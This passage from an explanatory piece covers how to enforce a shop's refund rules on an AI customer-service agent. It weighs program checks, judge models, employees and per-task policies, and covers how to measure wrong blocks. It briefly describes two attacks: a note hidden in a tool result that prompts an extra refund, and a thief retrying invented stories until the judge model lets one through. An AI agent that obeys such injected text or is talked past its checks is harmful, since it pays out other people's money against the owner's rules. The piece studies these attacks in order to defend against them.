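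A compiled check for R2 gives the same verdict however good the customer's story is, but if its formula doesn't treat a closed card as the owner intended, it gives the wrong verdict for every customer with a closed card until somebody corrects it. A judge might help most of those customers and turn away a few for no clear reason. It might also accept one invented story in a thousand, and a thief can keep trying until one works. For payments and private data, the compiled check's predictable errors are usually easier to tolerate, because the shop can find them by testing and fix them once. R5 contains no definite rule that a compiled check could guarantee, so using a judge there loses no guarantee.

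Even Google's example policy is written to limit the judge's discretion by ruling out excuses in advance. It allows the agent to send unreleased quarterly results only to addresses inside the company, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority". A program could check the addresses with certainty, and the judge would then only have to recognise quarterly results.

### Combining programs, models and people

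Hong and colleagues recommend that companies first find out which of their most important requirements a program can enforce, then use judge models for the critical ones it can't. Google similarly presents its judge as an addition to access controls, not a replacement for them.

If a call must pass both a hard check and a judge, the hard check's guarantee still holds, because the judge can only block more calls. However, the two together also block more legitimate calls. If the check wrongly stops 1% of legitimate calls and the judge independently stops 5%, about 6% are blocked (1 − 0.99 × 0.95). If the judge may release calls that the hard check has blocked, fewer legitimate calls are stopped, but anyone who persuades the judge gets past R2. The shop should therefore let the judge block a call or send it to an employee, and let only the employee make exceptions.

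For the shop, such a design could look like this.

| Rule | What a program enforces | What needs judgment | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | No order lookup before identification | Emergencies | An employee |
| R2 | Refunds only to the original method or an existing gift card | Closed cards | An employee, after checking with the bank |
| R3 | No refund without a click on "Approve" for that order and amount | Customers who can't use the button | An employee |
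| R4 | A standard message after each refund | Nothing | – |
| R5 | Accept returns up to 7 days late if the item is unopened; refuse after 60 | Everything in between | The agent with a judge model, or an employee above $200 |

The owner chooses the numbers for R5. They should cover only cases where she is sure of her answer, which leaves the kettle and dress cases to someone who can consider the facts.

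There may be no employee on duty when the man with the bottle writes. The shop could prepare for this by giving the agent another tool that takes an order number and returns only product names and safety information. R1's formula would not change, and the rule would still serve its purpose, because the tool reveals nothing that would help a stalker find anyone. This works only for emergencies that somebody has thought of, which is the limit Waismann described.

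*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes another kind of mixture, a system called Conseca in which a language model writes a policy for each task and a program enforces it. When Rossi asks to return a keyboard, the model might write a policy that allows one refund, for that order, up to the keyboard's price. The program would then block a second refund prompted by a note hidden in a tool result, even though R1 to R5 don't limit the number of refunds.

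Hong and colleagues are sceptical of policies for single tasks. If a model writes them, the system again depends on a model's reliability, and asking users to write a verifiable policy for every request is impractical. The shop would also have to compile a new policy for each conversation, with no time for anyone to review it. These policies are safest as an extra restriction on top of the fixed rules, because a mistake can then block something legitimate but can't permit a refund that R2 forbids. An agent that handles other people's money needs both the fixed rules, which express what the owner wants, and the single-task policies, which express what the customer wants.

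### Measuring agreement with the author

Completion rates and block rates are indirect evidence of whether the check preserves the owner's intent. The shop can measure this directly by showing her a sample of cases, without the monitor's verdicts, and asking what she would have done.

Overblocking is easier to measure than underblocking. The monitor logs every block, customers complain about some of them, and each exception an employee grants identifies a call that the formula blocked but the shop would allow. Reviewing a hundred blocked calls would give a reasonable estimate of the share that were blocked wrongly.

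Underblocking leaves no such record, because the monitor takes no action when it lets a call through. Wrongly allowed calls are also a smaller share of a much larger set. If the owner would have stopped one in 500 of the refunds that the monitor allowed, a random sample of 100 would have about an 82% chance of containing none of them (0.998^100). The shop would do better to review cases where trouble is likely, such as large refunds, new gift cards and customers who asked several times. Such a sample can't give an overall rate, but it can show the owner refunds that her rules allowed and she would have stopped.
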